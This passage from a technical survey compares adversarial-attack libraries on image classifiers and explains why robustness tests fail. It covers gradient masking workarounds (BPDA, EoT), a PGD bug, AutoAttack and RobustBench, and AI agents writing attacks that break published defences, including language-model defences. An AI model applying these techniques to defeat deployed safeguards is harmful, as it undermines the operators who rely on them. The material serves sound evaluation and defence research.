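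The extra starts may not explain the whole 65-point gap in ℓ1. The original entry for this norm is ℓ1-APGD, a variant whose update rule is designed for ℓ1 and accounts for the limits on pixel values. In ℓ∞, where the inventors' code has no such variant, ART's version scores 77.5% and the original 97.5%. In ℓ2, the averages are about 72% and 93%. These smaller gaps of about 20 points suggest that something besides the starts contributes to the gap in ℓ1.

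On ImageNet, the inventors' code scores only 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞, compared with 95.9% and 97% for Adversarial Library's version. Cinà and colleagues point out that the two use different losses by default. The original uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. Adversarial Library uses the difference of logits ratio, which is the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit, divided by the spread of the top logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change this ratio, but it can make the cross-entropy gradient almost vanish.

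The loss is a plausible cause, but Cinà and colleagues report no run with the losses swapped. On CIFAR-10, the two versions are only about two points apart in ℓ2 despite their different losses. The paper's table of top attacks groups the two as having similar results for ℓ2 on ImageNet, which contradicts the 36.2% in the text.

The Torchattacks documentation gives another set of APGD defaults: ten steps, one start and cross-entropy loss. So "APGD with default settings" can mean one or five starts, either of two losses, and as few as ten steps.

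*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the benchmark's results and advises people to audit an implementation before relying on it. It attributes the 90.9% in ℓ1 to Adversarial Library, but that figure belongs to the code written by the attack's inventors. Adversarial Library's scores on the five models average only about 81%.

The AttackBench paper and website both give totals of 102 implementations from six libraries. Libraries change, so anyone who uses APGD in ART should check the number of starts, set by `nb_random_init`, in their own version.

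### Where implementations agree

Cinà and colleagues tested FGSM in the ℓ∞ norm in five libraries, and it got the same score in all five on each CIFAR-10 model. On the undefended model, that score was 56.2%. The attack has one step and no random start, which leaves little room for implementations to differ.

The five matching FGSM results are the best evidence that libraries can agree. The code is probably right, but agreement doesn't make FGSM a strong attack. It is among the five lowest-ranked attacks in its norm, with a global optimality of 62.9%, and a better attack would find much smaller changes to the input.

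PGD has more settings, and its scores vary more. The table gives optimality in the ℓ∞ norm for two of the CIFAR-10 models and the average over all five.

| Library | Undefended model | Adversarially trained model | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Library | 96.9% | 95.9% | 93.2% |
| Foolbox | 95.4% | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Torchattacks | 88.6% | 97.8% | 89.4% |
| DeepRobust | 86.0% | 97.9% | 89.1% |
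| ART | 77.4% | 96.8% | 88.2% |

The averages are close, but the libraries' order reverses between the two models. Adversarial Library and Foolbox do best on the undefended model and worst on the adversarially trained one. Step size probably explains much of this. Foolbox's default step is a fixed fraction of ε, while Torchattacks defaults to 2/255 regardless of ε. An undefended model often fails at an ε of about 1/255, where a step of 2/255 moves every pixel to an edge of its allowed range and the attack can't reach the values in between. The same step is reasonable on a robust model, which needs a larger ε.

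### Strong and weak cases in every library

No library is best in every case. The adversarially trained, confidence-calibrated, certified and gradient-hiding models in the next table are the CIFAR-10 models described above. Percentages are optimality scores unless marked as success rates. The figure in brackets is for another implementation of the same attack on the same model. FMN is the fast minimum-norm attack, and BIM is the basic iterative method (PGD without the random start).

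| Library | A strong case | A weak case |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Library | PGD, ℓ∞, confidence-calibrated: 97.3% (Torchattacks 85.1%) | Carlini-Wagner, ℓ∞, confidence-calibrated: 0.6% (ART 61.7%) |
| Foolbox | Elastic net, ℓ1, adversarially trained: 86% (ART 58%) | FMN, ℓ2, adversarially trained: 48.0% (original 96.4%) |
| ART | PGD, ℓ∞, gradient-hiding: 86.6% (Foolbox 76.0%) | BIM, ℓ2, adversarially trained: 23.8% (Foolbox 95.3%) |
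| CleverHans | Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2, confidence-calibrated: 95.2% (Foolbox 77.0%) | Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2, certified: 76.3% success (Foolbox 99.6%) |
| DeepRobust | PGD, ℓ∞, adversarially trained: 97.9% (Foolbox 94.6%) | PGD, ℓ2, adversarially trained: 9.5% success (Foolbox 100%) |
| Torchattacks | PGD, ℓ2, adversarially trained: 94.9% (Adversarial Library 29.4%) | Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2, confidence-calibrated: 44.8% (CleverHans 95.2%) |

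A library's reputation is therefore a poor guide to any particular attack in it. Foolbox's FMN matches the original almost exactly in ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but it averages 54% in ℓ2, compared with 89% for the original, and crashes in ℓ0. In ART, BIM averages about 23% in ℓ2 while PGD averages 82%, although the two attacks differ only in how they start. A random start can't account for a difference that large, so the cause is more likely to be in the settings or the code.

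Some implementations also waste passes. ART's Carlini-Wagner attack and the original code for FAB, a minimum-norm attack, need the gradient of the difference between two logits. They compute the two gradients in separate backward passes and subtract, although one pass through the difference gives the same result. In an ordinary test this only makes the attack slower, but when passes are capped it also reduces the number of steps. ART's DeepFool used all 2,000 passes on the undefended model and fooled it on 78.1% of images, while the original DeepFool code reached 96.3% with 28 passes.

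Several implementations didn't run properly at all:

- The original code for the Brendel-Bethge attack crashes if its starting points are not all misclassified.
- DeepFool in Torchattacks fails on a batch of images when it meets certain labels.
- FAB in Torchattacks crashes in ℓ1, because the code handles only ℓ2 and ℓ∞.
- FMN in Foolbox crashes in ℓ0 with an out-of-bounds error.

ART's version of the Jacobian saliency map attack has no untargeted mode, so Cinà and colleagues list it with these faults too.

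APGD in Torchattacks made one forward pass and no backward passes, but raised no error to alert the user. Its 5.2% success rate on the undefended model came entirely from images that the model misclassifies without an attack. A user who trusted this result would conclude that an undefended network is almost perfectly robust.

### Torchattacks' own comparison

The makers of one library published a smaller test in Torchattacks' *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch*. They ran four attacks from Torchattacks, Foolbox and ART on the first 50 CIFAR-10 images, against three robust models from the RobustBench collection. FGSM gave the same robust accuracy in all three libraries on every model, and so did PGD in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The Carlini-Wagner attack did not. These are the results for the model called Wong2020:

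| Library | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD, ℓ∞ | Accuracy under Carlini-Wagner | Average ℓ2 change, Carlini-Wagner | Time, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torchattacks | 48% | 44% | 14% | 0.61 | 4.4 s |
| Foolbox | 48% | 44% | 32% | 0.41 | 4.5 s |
| ART | 48% | 44% | 24% | 0.71 | 71.6 s |

With 50 images, each image counts for two percentage points, so the agreement on PGD could hide small differences. Still, the PGD results matched on all three models and in both norms, which suggests that the three libraries give much the same result with a fixed budget and matching settings. If so, the spread in AttackBench's PGD scores would come mainly from the libraries' defaults.

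In Torchattacks' own comparison of Carlini-Wagner implementations, Torchattacks had the highest success rate and Foolbox had the smallest perturbation. But an attack's average perturbation can be small because it fails on the hard images. Suppose three images need changes of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2. An attack that finds all three averages 0.6, while a worse attack that misses the last one averages 0.3 over its successes. AttackBench's score avoids this problem because failures add to the area under the curve. The comparison with ART is easier to interpret, since Torchattacks' version fooled the model more often and with smaller changes.

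AttackBench reports the opposite order for the same attack. On its adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, Carlini-Wagner succeeded on 72.9% of images in Torchattacks and 100% in Foolbox. The attack's result depends on the constant c. Torchattacks leaves users to search for a good value themselves because the search takes a long time, but it includes an example of how to do it. A test will therefore favour Torchattacks if it uses a well-chosen c, but not if it uses the defaults.

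### Run times

Cinà and colleagues also timed every implementation on a shared cluster with V100 graphics processors. The table gives the times in seconds for the undefended CIFAR-10 model. Blank cells are combinations they didn't report.

| Library | PGD, ℓ∞ | FMN, ℓ∞ | Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | Carlini-Wagner, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Library | 261 | 271 | 262 | 207 |
| Foolbox | 727 | 263 | 210 | |
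| Torchattacks | 696 | | 53 | |
| DeepRobust | 707 | | | |
| CleverHans | | | 282 | |
| ART | 799 | | 284 | 2,270 |

Adversarial Library's lead on PGD comes mostly from how the benchmark works. The benchmark searches for the smallest ε, and the search soon needs a different value for each image. Adversarial Library accepts a separate ε for every image in a batch, but the other libraries don't, so their searches are much slower. The advantage disappears for FMN, which needs no search, and for anyone who tests a model at a single ε.

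Carlini-Wagner in Torchattacks stopped after about 400 passes, when most of the others used between 1,500 and 2,000, so its low runtime doesn't show that the code is fast. In ℓ2, time per pass is nearly the same in Foolbox, ART and Adversarial Library, so the sixteenfold gap between ART and Foolbox in Torchattacks' comparison probably came from extra passes, which AttackBench's cap prevents. In ℓ∞, however, ART took about eight times as long per pass as Adversarial Library, so ART's ℓ∞ code is itself slow.

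ART's PGD was 10% slower than Foolbox's here, but Catal and Günther found it three times slower. For FGSM, they measured 0.82 minutes in ART and 0.25 in CleverHans, with Foolbox in between. In Torchattacks' test, PGD took twice as long in ART as in Foolbox on the fastest model and 1.4 times as long on the slowest, so a time measured on a small network is a poor guide to the time on a large one.

### Objections to the benchmark

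A cap on passes penalises random restarts, which are useful when there is no cap. With plenty of time at one ε, running ART's APGD from five starts gives a result at least as good as running it from the first alone. APGD's 26% therefore fairly measures how efficiently the default version searches for the smallest change, but it doesn't show that ART's code is wrong. The same applies to Carlini-Wagner, which Cinà and colleagues had to shorten. The cap can't explain every gap, though. On the adversarially trained model, PGD in ℓ2 used about 1,990 passes in both Torchattacks and Adversarial Library, but scored 94.9% in one and 29.4% in the other.

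Users can also change the defaults, and an expert would, but AttackBench tests attacks with the default settings. This is realistic, because a shared library is meant to let people use attacks without knowing each one in detail. Many of the low scores would therefore improve with a different setting and no new code. A paper that names only the library and the attack leaves out settings that can change the result more than the choice of library does.

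Some optimality scores are hard to reconcile with the formula. An attack that changes no predictions should score zero, but the Torchattacks APGD run that never computed a gradient scores 66% in the full tables. FAB in Torchattacks scores 61%, although it succeeded on only 5% of images in ℓ1. Other failed attacks score close to zero. Optimality scores are therefore much more reliable for implementations that eventually fool the model on nearly every image. For the rest, the success rate is a better guide.

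The benchmark's creators also had a stake in the results. According to Ecosyste.ms, Adversarial Library belongs to Jérôme Rony, joint first author of the AttackBench paper. Rony also led the work on DDN, which ranks first in ℓ2. Two of his co-authors led the work on other attacks, Antonio Cinà on σ-zero, which ranks first in ℓ0, and Maura Pintor on FMN. The cap of 1,000 steps is common in the field, but three of the four papers cited for it are by the benchmark's creators, so it suits attacks they had already designed for that length.

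There is some evidence against a serious bias. Other researchers' attacks lead in the remaining two norms on CIFAR-10, PDPGD in ℓ1 and a targeted form of APGD in ℓ∞. The code is public, so anyone can repeat the runs. The tables also include very poor results for Rony's own library, such as 29.4% for PGD and 0.6% for Carlini-Wagner. Anyone who wanted the library to look good could easily have fixed errors of that kind before publication.

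## Telling a robust model from a failed test

Suppose a tester runs PGD on a newly defended model, and the model still classifies 80% of the images correctly. Either the model is robust or the attack was weak, and the tester can't tell which from the accuracy alone.

A model is robust at an input if no permitted change causes an error. PGD with 100 steps tries about 100 permitted changes out of a vast number, so its failure rules out only those. To infer robustness, the tester needs reason to think the attack would have found an adversarial example if one existed. This requires that the attack ran on the complete system, including the defence, with gradients that pointed towards errors and enough steps to reach them. The code must also have returned what the search found. Even then, the accuracy measured under attack is only a well-supported upper bound on the model's robust accuracy.

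A few models come with a mathematical guarantee, which also gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked an MNIST model of this kind. Its robust accuracy was 93.96% under attack and is guaranteed to be at least 93.32%, so the true figure lies in that narrow range. On harder images, guarantees come with much lower accuracy. RobustBench, the public ranking of robust classifiers, lists a CIFAR-10 model with a guaranteed robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured 32.64%, but that model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.68% for the leading model, which has no guarantee.

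### Six ways for an attack to fail

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) sorts the reasons gradient attacks fail into six groups, each with a remedy and an indicator that a program can compute.

| Failure | Indicator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the troublesome part on the backward pass |
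| Random gradients | The loss varies by 10% or more at points very close to the input | Average over the randomness |
| Faulty code | The attack passed through a misclassified image but returned a correctly classified one | Keep the best image found |
| Too few steps | The last 10 steps still produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or another step size |
| Attack that ignores the defence | The image fools the model the attack ran on, but not the defended one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
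| Bad local minimum | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different loss |

The last indicator works because an attack with no limit on the change could turn the input into a picture of something else, so an adversarial example certainly exists. An attack that still can't find one is stuck, and its failure at a small ε is not evidence that the model is robust.

The indicator for random gradients compares the loss L₀ at the input with the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at 100 random points within about 0.001 of it:

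> V = min(1, (1/100) · Σ |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀|)

V averaged 0.0006 for an adversarially trained model, 0.41 for a defence with a very jagged loss, and 1.00 for one that transforms its inputs at random. Pintor and colleagues set the threshold low, at 0.1, because they consider a missed failure much worse than a false alarm. They chose it using the same models they report results on, so it may need adjusting for other models.

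They recommend checking the gradients on about ten images before the main attack, since a full run is wasted if the gradients are unusable. After the run, the tester checks the next three indicators, applies the remedies and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the model still looks robust, the tester runs the unlimited attack last. Even if none of the indicators shows a problem, the test may still have failed in a way they don't cover.

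### Gradient masking

The first two failures are forms of gradient masking, in which a model has adversarial examples but its gradients don't lead to them. Defenders often cause it by accident.

Suppose a defence for the three-feature classifier from the first section rounds every feature to the nearest 0.1 before classification. A tiny change to a feature usually has no effect after rounding, so the gradient is zero. FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of zero, so it returns the input unchanged and the model appears perfectly robust. But the adversarial example at (0.4, 0.6, 0.4) is still misclassified, because rounding doesn't change it.

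The standard answer is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack uses the real defence to compute predictions, but pretends on the backward pass that the troublesome part does nothing or is some smooth function. In PyTorch this takes one extra line:

```python
def defended(x):
    rounded = torch.round(x * 10) / 10
    return net(x + (rounded - x).detach())
```

The network receives exactly `rounded`. The `detach` call excludes the rounding from the gradient computation, so the gradient passes through as if the network had received `x` itself. FGSM then finds the signs (−1, +1, −1) and flips the label.

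Defences that behave randomly need another remedy, called expectation over transformation (EoT). If the model rotates each image by a random angle, a gradient computed for one angle may be useless for the next. The attack therefore averages the gradient over n random draws tᵢ of the transformation:

> g ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓL(θ, tᵢ(x), y)

Averaging n draws reduces the noise by a factor of √n but takes n times as much computation. Croce and Hein use 20 draws per step, which makes the noise about 4.5 times smaller but multiplies the attack's computation by 20. They also judge success over five runs, because a random model can give a different label each time.

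Gradients can also vanish for purely numerical reasons. When a model is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. One CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, but only 41.16% under a targeted version with the difference of logits ratio loss. Dividing the model's logits by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, made an ordinary cross-entropy attack much more effective.

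### The last-step fault in PGD

Pintor and colleagues found one failure in the libraries themselves. During a PGD run, an image may fool the model at step 30 but not at step 40. The PGD code in CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6 returned the last image even if only an earlier one had worked. In CleverHans and ART, every framework's version of the code had this fault.

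Suppose a model classifies 1,000 test images correctly before the attack. PGD fools it on 600 of them at some step, but the model classifies 40 of those correctly again by the final step. The library then reports 560 successes and a robust accuracy of 44%, although the attack has shown the true figure is at most 40%.

An image can go back to being classified correctly even while the loss keeps rising. Suppose a model with three classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.45 and another class 0.55. The predicted label is wrong, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.80. If the next step changes the probabilities to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the loss rises to 0.92 but the label is right again. Keeping the image with the highest loss would therefore not fully correct the fault, so the code has to check the label at every step.

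How much the fault matters depends on the model. It affected 23% of images for the defence with the jagged loss, 33% for the one with random transformations, and 12% of the programs in a test on a Windows malware detector. It never occurred on the undefended or the adversarially trained image classifier. The fault therefore probably has little effect on published PGD scores for ordinary adversarially trained models, but it may make scores for noisy defences quite inaccurate. AttackBench's comparison of libraries doesn't reveal the fault, because its wrapper keeps the best image from any step of an attack.

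CleverHans is still at version 4.0.0, which has the fault. ART and Foolbox have had later releases, and testers can measure the fault in whatever copy they have installed. This PyTorch wrapper records every image that fools the model at any point:

```python
class Recorder(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, net, labels):
        super().__init__()
        self.net, self.labels = net, labels
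        self.fooled = torch.zeros_like(labels, dtype=torch.bool)

    def forward(self, x):
        logits = self.net(x)
        self.fooled |= logits.argmax(1) != self.labels
        return logits

recorder = Recorder(net, labels).eval()
x_adv = attack(recorder, images, labels)
recorder(x_adv)   # include the final images
best = 1 - recorder.fooled.float().mean()
last = (net(x_adv).argmax(1) == labels).float().mean()
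```

If `last` is higher than `best`, the attack discarded successful adversarial examples, and `best` is the number to report. The wrapper works for a single ε and for attacks that, like PGD, send the whole batch in a fixed order and stay within the budget at every step.

AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, had a related fault. If it found no adversarial example, it returned the original image instead of the altered one. This makes no difference in a direct attack, but in a transfer attack the altered image might have fooled the target even though it didn't fool the substitute.

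### Seven defences, tested again

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original tests of seven published defences on 100 images each, checked the indicators, and corrected the problems they found. They also ran APGD with each of its two usual losses, cross-entropy (CE) and the difference of logits ratio (DLR). The figures are robust accuracies.

| Defence | Main failures | Original test | APGD, CE | APGD, DLR | Corrected test |
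|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unusable gradients | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Random gradients, last-step fault | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Random gradients, last-step fault | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Too few steps, faulty PGD | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
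| JPEG compression | Unusable gradients, attack ignored the defence | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Too few steps, bad local minimum | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The original test for JPEG compression is to attack the undefended network, then try the resulting adversarial examples on the defended one. The paper's appendix gives 85% for that test instead of 74%.

The causes were often trivial. The makers of the ensemble defence had run ten steps of PGD, and 100 steps brought accuracy to zero. Two defences had been tested with a PGD that left out the sign function, so the steps were too small for the attack to work. Other researchers already knew that six of the seven tests were wrong, so the exercise partly tested whether the indicators would have caught known mistakes. Deep neural rejection was a new case, and several of its makers also co-wrote the paper.

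APGD without human help did well in some cases and badly in others, and neither loss was reliably better. For instance, it did not account for the image compression in the JPEG defence.

Pintor and colleagues then ran APGD without a limit on six newer models, most of them from RobustBench. On each, the unlimited attack got stuck on at least two of ten images, and they call all six evaluations unreliable. That judgment is probably too strong, because RobustBench still lists no figure lower than AutoAttack's for four of the six, so better attacks have yet to show that those scores were far off. The indicator shows that an attack can get stuck, but it doesn't measure how much robust accuracy would fall if the attack were improved.

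### Adaptive attacks

The corrections for JPEG compression and deep neural rejection were adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. If the defence then changes, attackers have to account for the change.

Deep neural rejection is a defence that adds a "reject" class for suspicious inputs. An ordinary attack pushes the image away from its correct label and may push it into the reject class, where the attack gets stuck. The corrected attack avoids that class while it searches for a wrong label.

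An adaptive test can still fail to expose a weak defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, although the original papers had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need tuning to the particular defence.

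### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein instead wanted a test that anybody could run on any new defence without choosing settings, so they built AutoAttack from four complementary attacks. For each attack, the last column of the table gives the largest gap between a model's robust accuracy under that attack and its robust accuracy under the best of the four.

| Part | Access | Effort per image | Worst failure |
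|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Gradients | 100 steps | 89 points |
| APGD with targeted DLR | Gradients | 100 steps for each of 9 wrong classes | Under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | Gradients | 100 steps for each of 9 wrong classes | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Scores | 5,000 queries | 70 points |

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models.

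An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but together they give zero. On the k-winners-take-all model, robust accuracy was 32.34% under targeted APGD and 20.44% under Square Attack, while FAB failed completely. The four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%.

For 48 of 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. For the other model, it was 0.03 points higher. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of them. One model had a published robust accuracy of 31.4%, but its accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy loss and zero under targeted APGD.

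Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, not the ultimate attack. It also doesn't fit every model. Its targeted DLR loss uses the four highest logits, so it can't run on a malware detector with two classes. Three of its four attacks also need gradients.

### RobustBench and the limits of a fixed test

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to submitted models and ranks them. The main list is for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

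| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model (WideResNet-94-16, 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same model with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Mądry and colleagues' model | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

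In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models on the list, none published after 2024. The leading model trained on 300 million synthetic images as well as the standard data, and it still fails on more than a quarter of the test images.

The second row shows how a fixed test such as AutoAttack can indicate an improvement for which there is no good evidence. MeanSparse is an operation that can be added to a finished network. Under AutoAttack, it appears to improve the leading model by 1.57 points, which would put the modified model in first place. An attack that handles the added operation with BPDA lowers the score to 73.10%, which is 0.61 points below the model without MeanSparse. On another network, an apparent gain of about one point became a loss of about two.

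RobustBench ranks models by the best known attack for this reason, and it invites adaptive evaluations so that defenders don't just tune their models to AutoAttack. It also flags results that look unreliable, for example when Square Attack does better than the gradient attacks. The neural ODE and k-winners-take-all entries have this flag, but MeanSparse does not.

The list's maintainers argue that a standard test can estimate robustness accurately for most models if they restrict which kinds of model they accept. The list partly supports this, because for most entries the best known robustness estimate equals AutoAttack's or is within a tenth of a percentage point of it. But few of those entries have faced a serious adaptive attack, so the agreement may partly reflect a lack of attempts.

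People also change the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses a quarter of the test images, which gives scores about half a point higher than RobustBench's. That is enough to move a model up a place near the top of RobustBench's leaderboard, so such scores are comparable only with others from the same test.

### What went wrong with DEEPSEC

DEEPSEC, the 2019 platform for testing attacks and defences, was also meant to make results comparable. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) reports nearly every kind of error described above in that one system.

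The most serious flaw was that DEEPSEC generated its adversarial examples on an undefended model and then tested the defended models on them. DEEPSEC described this as a white-box test, but it measures only whether adversarial examples transfer between models. It also judged defences by their average accuracy across attacks, although a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. The average combined attacks under different norms, and half of them were ℓ∞ attacks.

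DEEPSEC's attack code was also weak. DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 30.4% for FGSM on MNIST, while Carlini's code reached 66% on the same model. It reported 76% for the Jacobian saliency map attack, compared with 95% for the CleverHans version. Carlini, who co-wrote the CleverHans report, examined four attacks and one defence in DEEPSEC and found a significant flaw in each.

Some of the results should have raised suspicion without any new experiments. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 did worse than one with a budget of 0.2, even though the larger budget allows every change the smaller one does. In another comparison, a strong attack succeeded on 163 of 1,000 images and a weak one on about 52. The weak attack appeared to win by 39% to 16.3% because its rate was calculated over only the 134 images that had already fooled the undefended model.

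DEEPSEC also gave no margins of error. Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so chance could explain many of the differences between attacks.

### AI agents that write attacks

An AI agent may be able to read a defence and work out how to get around it, which a fixed collection of attacks can't do. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 75 defences. Of these, 51 are researchers' own code or other people's versions of it, and 24 come from a self-study course whose code is short and clear. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to write a program that alters the images by no more than a set amount. A defence counts as broken if the altered images cut its accuracy to less than half the original level.

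General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that follows the steps a human attacker would take. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got the defence to classify images in 31 of the 51 real cases and obtained gradients in 22. FGSM then worked in 13 cases and PGD in 11. In most cases, then, the agent failed before it could run either attack. In one case, it replaced a part that had no gradient with a useless made-up gradient, the sum of the pixels. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, because the agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version.

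Success on course exercises poorly predicted success on real code. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, reports that by July 2025 a newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. Several agents together broke 87% and 37%. Those models are now more than a year old, so the scores are best read as a minimum for current agents. A break in the benchmark also doesn't prove that a defence is weak, since Carlini and colleagues may have used a simplified version or poor settings.

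Studies of language models support the same conclusion. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents with access to more than 30 earlier attacks wrote new ones that outperformed them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that none of 12 language-model defences withstood strong adaptive attacks, most of which people had designed or guided.

Tramèr and Carlini wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, yet both helped make AutoAdvExBench. The two positions can be reconciled because the 2020 argument was that no fixed procedure suits every defence, and an agent that has read a defence's code doesn't follow a fixed procedure.

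Passing a library's standard attacks is therefore weaker evidence that a defence will hold, because an attacker no longer needs much expertise or money to go beyond them. The early agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. *Claudini* proposes agent-written attacks as the new minimum for testing a defence, the role Croce and Hein gave AutoAttack in 2020. The libraries are still useful for building those attacks, since the benchmark's agent builds its own from FGSM and PGD. A successful attack can be verified in seconds, but an agent's failure is no better evidence of robustness than PGD's, because the agent may simply have failed to get the code running.

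### A test procedure

The following order puts the cheap checks first.

1. Write down the claim. State the norm, ε, what the attacker can see, and every part of the system, including any detector or image processing. For a detector, decide whether a rejected image counts as a success for the attacker.
2. Test the attack code on models with known results. An undefended CIFAR-10 network should fall to about 0% at 8/255, and a model from RobustBench should come close to its listed score. Cinà and colleagues consider this check especially important in safety-critical or regulatory work.
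3. Check the gradients of the defended model on ten images. If they are zero, use BPDA or rescale the logits. If the loss jumps around, use EoT. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, runs checks of this kind before its attacks.
4. Run PGD with no limit on the change. Accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, change the loss before going any further.
5. Run PGD at the chosen ε with at least 100 steps and several random starts, and record every success along the way. Double the number of steps until the result stops changing. Repeat at a few other values of ε and check that accuracy never rises as the budget grows.
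6. Run AutoAttack, or at least one attack that uses gradients and one that doesn't. Count an image as robust only if it survived every attack so far. If Square Attack fools many images that the gradient attacks missed, go back to step 3.
7. Write an attack for this particular defence. A good place to start is any image that fools the network alone but not the complete system, because it shows which part the attack has to get past. Give an AI agent the code as well, and check its results independently.
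8. Report robust accuracy as an upper bound, along with the library version, framework, settings, number of images and the attacks that failed. With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 40%, the margin of error from sampling alone is about 3 points either way.

A tester who is only comparing two versions of the same adversarially trained model can usually stop after step 6. Anyone who claims that a new kind of defence works also needs step 7, because the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke all failed at that step.

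## Using the libraries to harden a model

Hardening means changing a model, or the system around it, so that attacks succeed less often. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which Nicolae and colleagues describe, has code for four kinds of defence:

| Kind | How it works | Examples in ART |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Changes the model's weights | Adversarial training, TRADES |
| Preprocessing | Changes the input before the model receives it | Feature squeezing, JPEG compression, thermometer encoding |
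| Detection | Flags suspicious inputs | Detectors that examine the input or the network's inner layers |
| Certification | Proves that no change within some distance alters the prediction | Randomised smoothing, interval bounds |

Adversarial training has held up best of any defence. In their report on CleverHans, Papernot and colleagues called it the most successful to date, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) still calls it the most reliable known.

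### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training inputs. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the worst permitted version of each input. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimum over the weights of a maximum over the perturbations:

> min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

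No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so an attack such as PGD approximates it:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Run PGD on them against the model's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Update the weights to lower that loss.
5. Repeat with the next batch. The attack has to run again in every pass through the data, because the weights have changed.

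Danskin's theorem justifies step 4. For smooth functions, the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation is also a gradient of the worst-case loss, so an update that follows it downhill lowers both. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

PGD with K steps needs K forward and backward passes, and the weight update needs one more. With K = 10, adversarial training therefore takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

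Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using seven-step PGD. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, its accuracy was 45.8%. RobustBench lists the model at 44.04% under AutoAttack, so later, stronger attacks have lowered the original estimate by less than two points. The method needs a large enough network. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

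### TRADES

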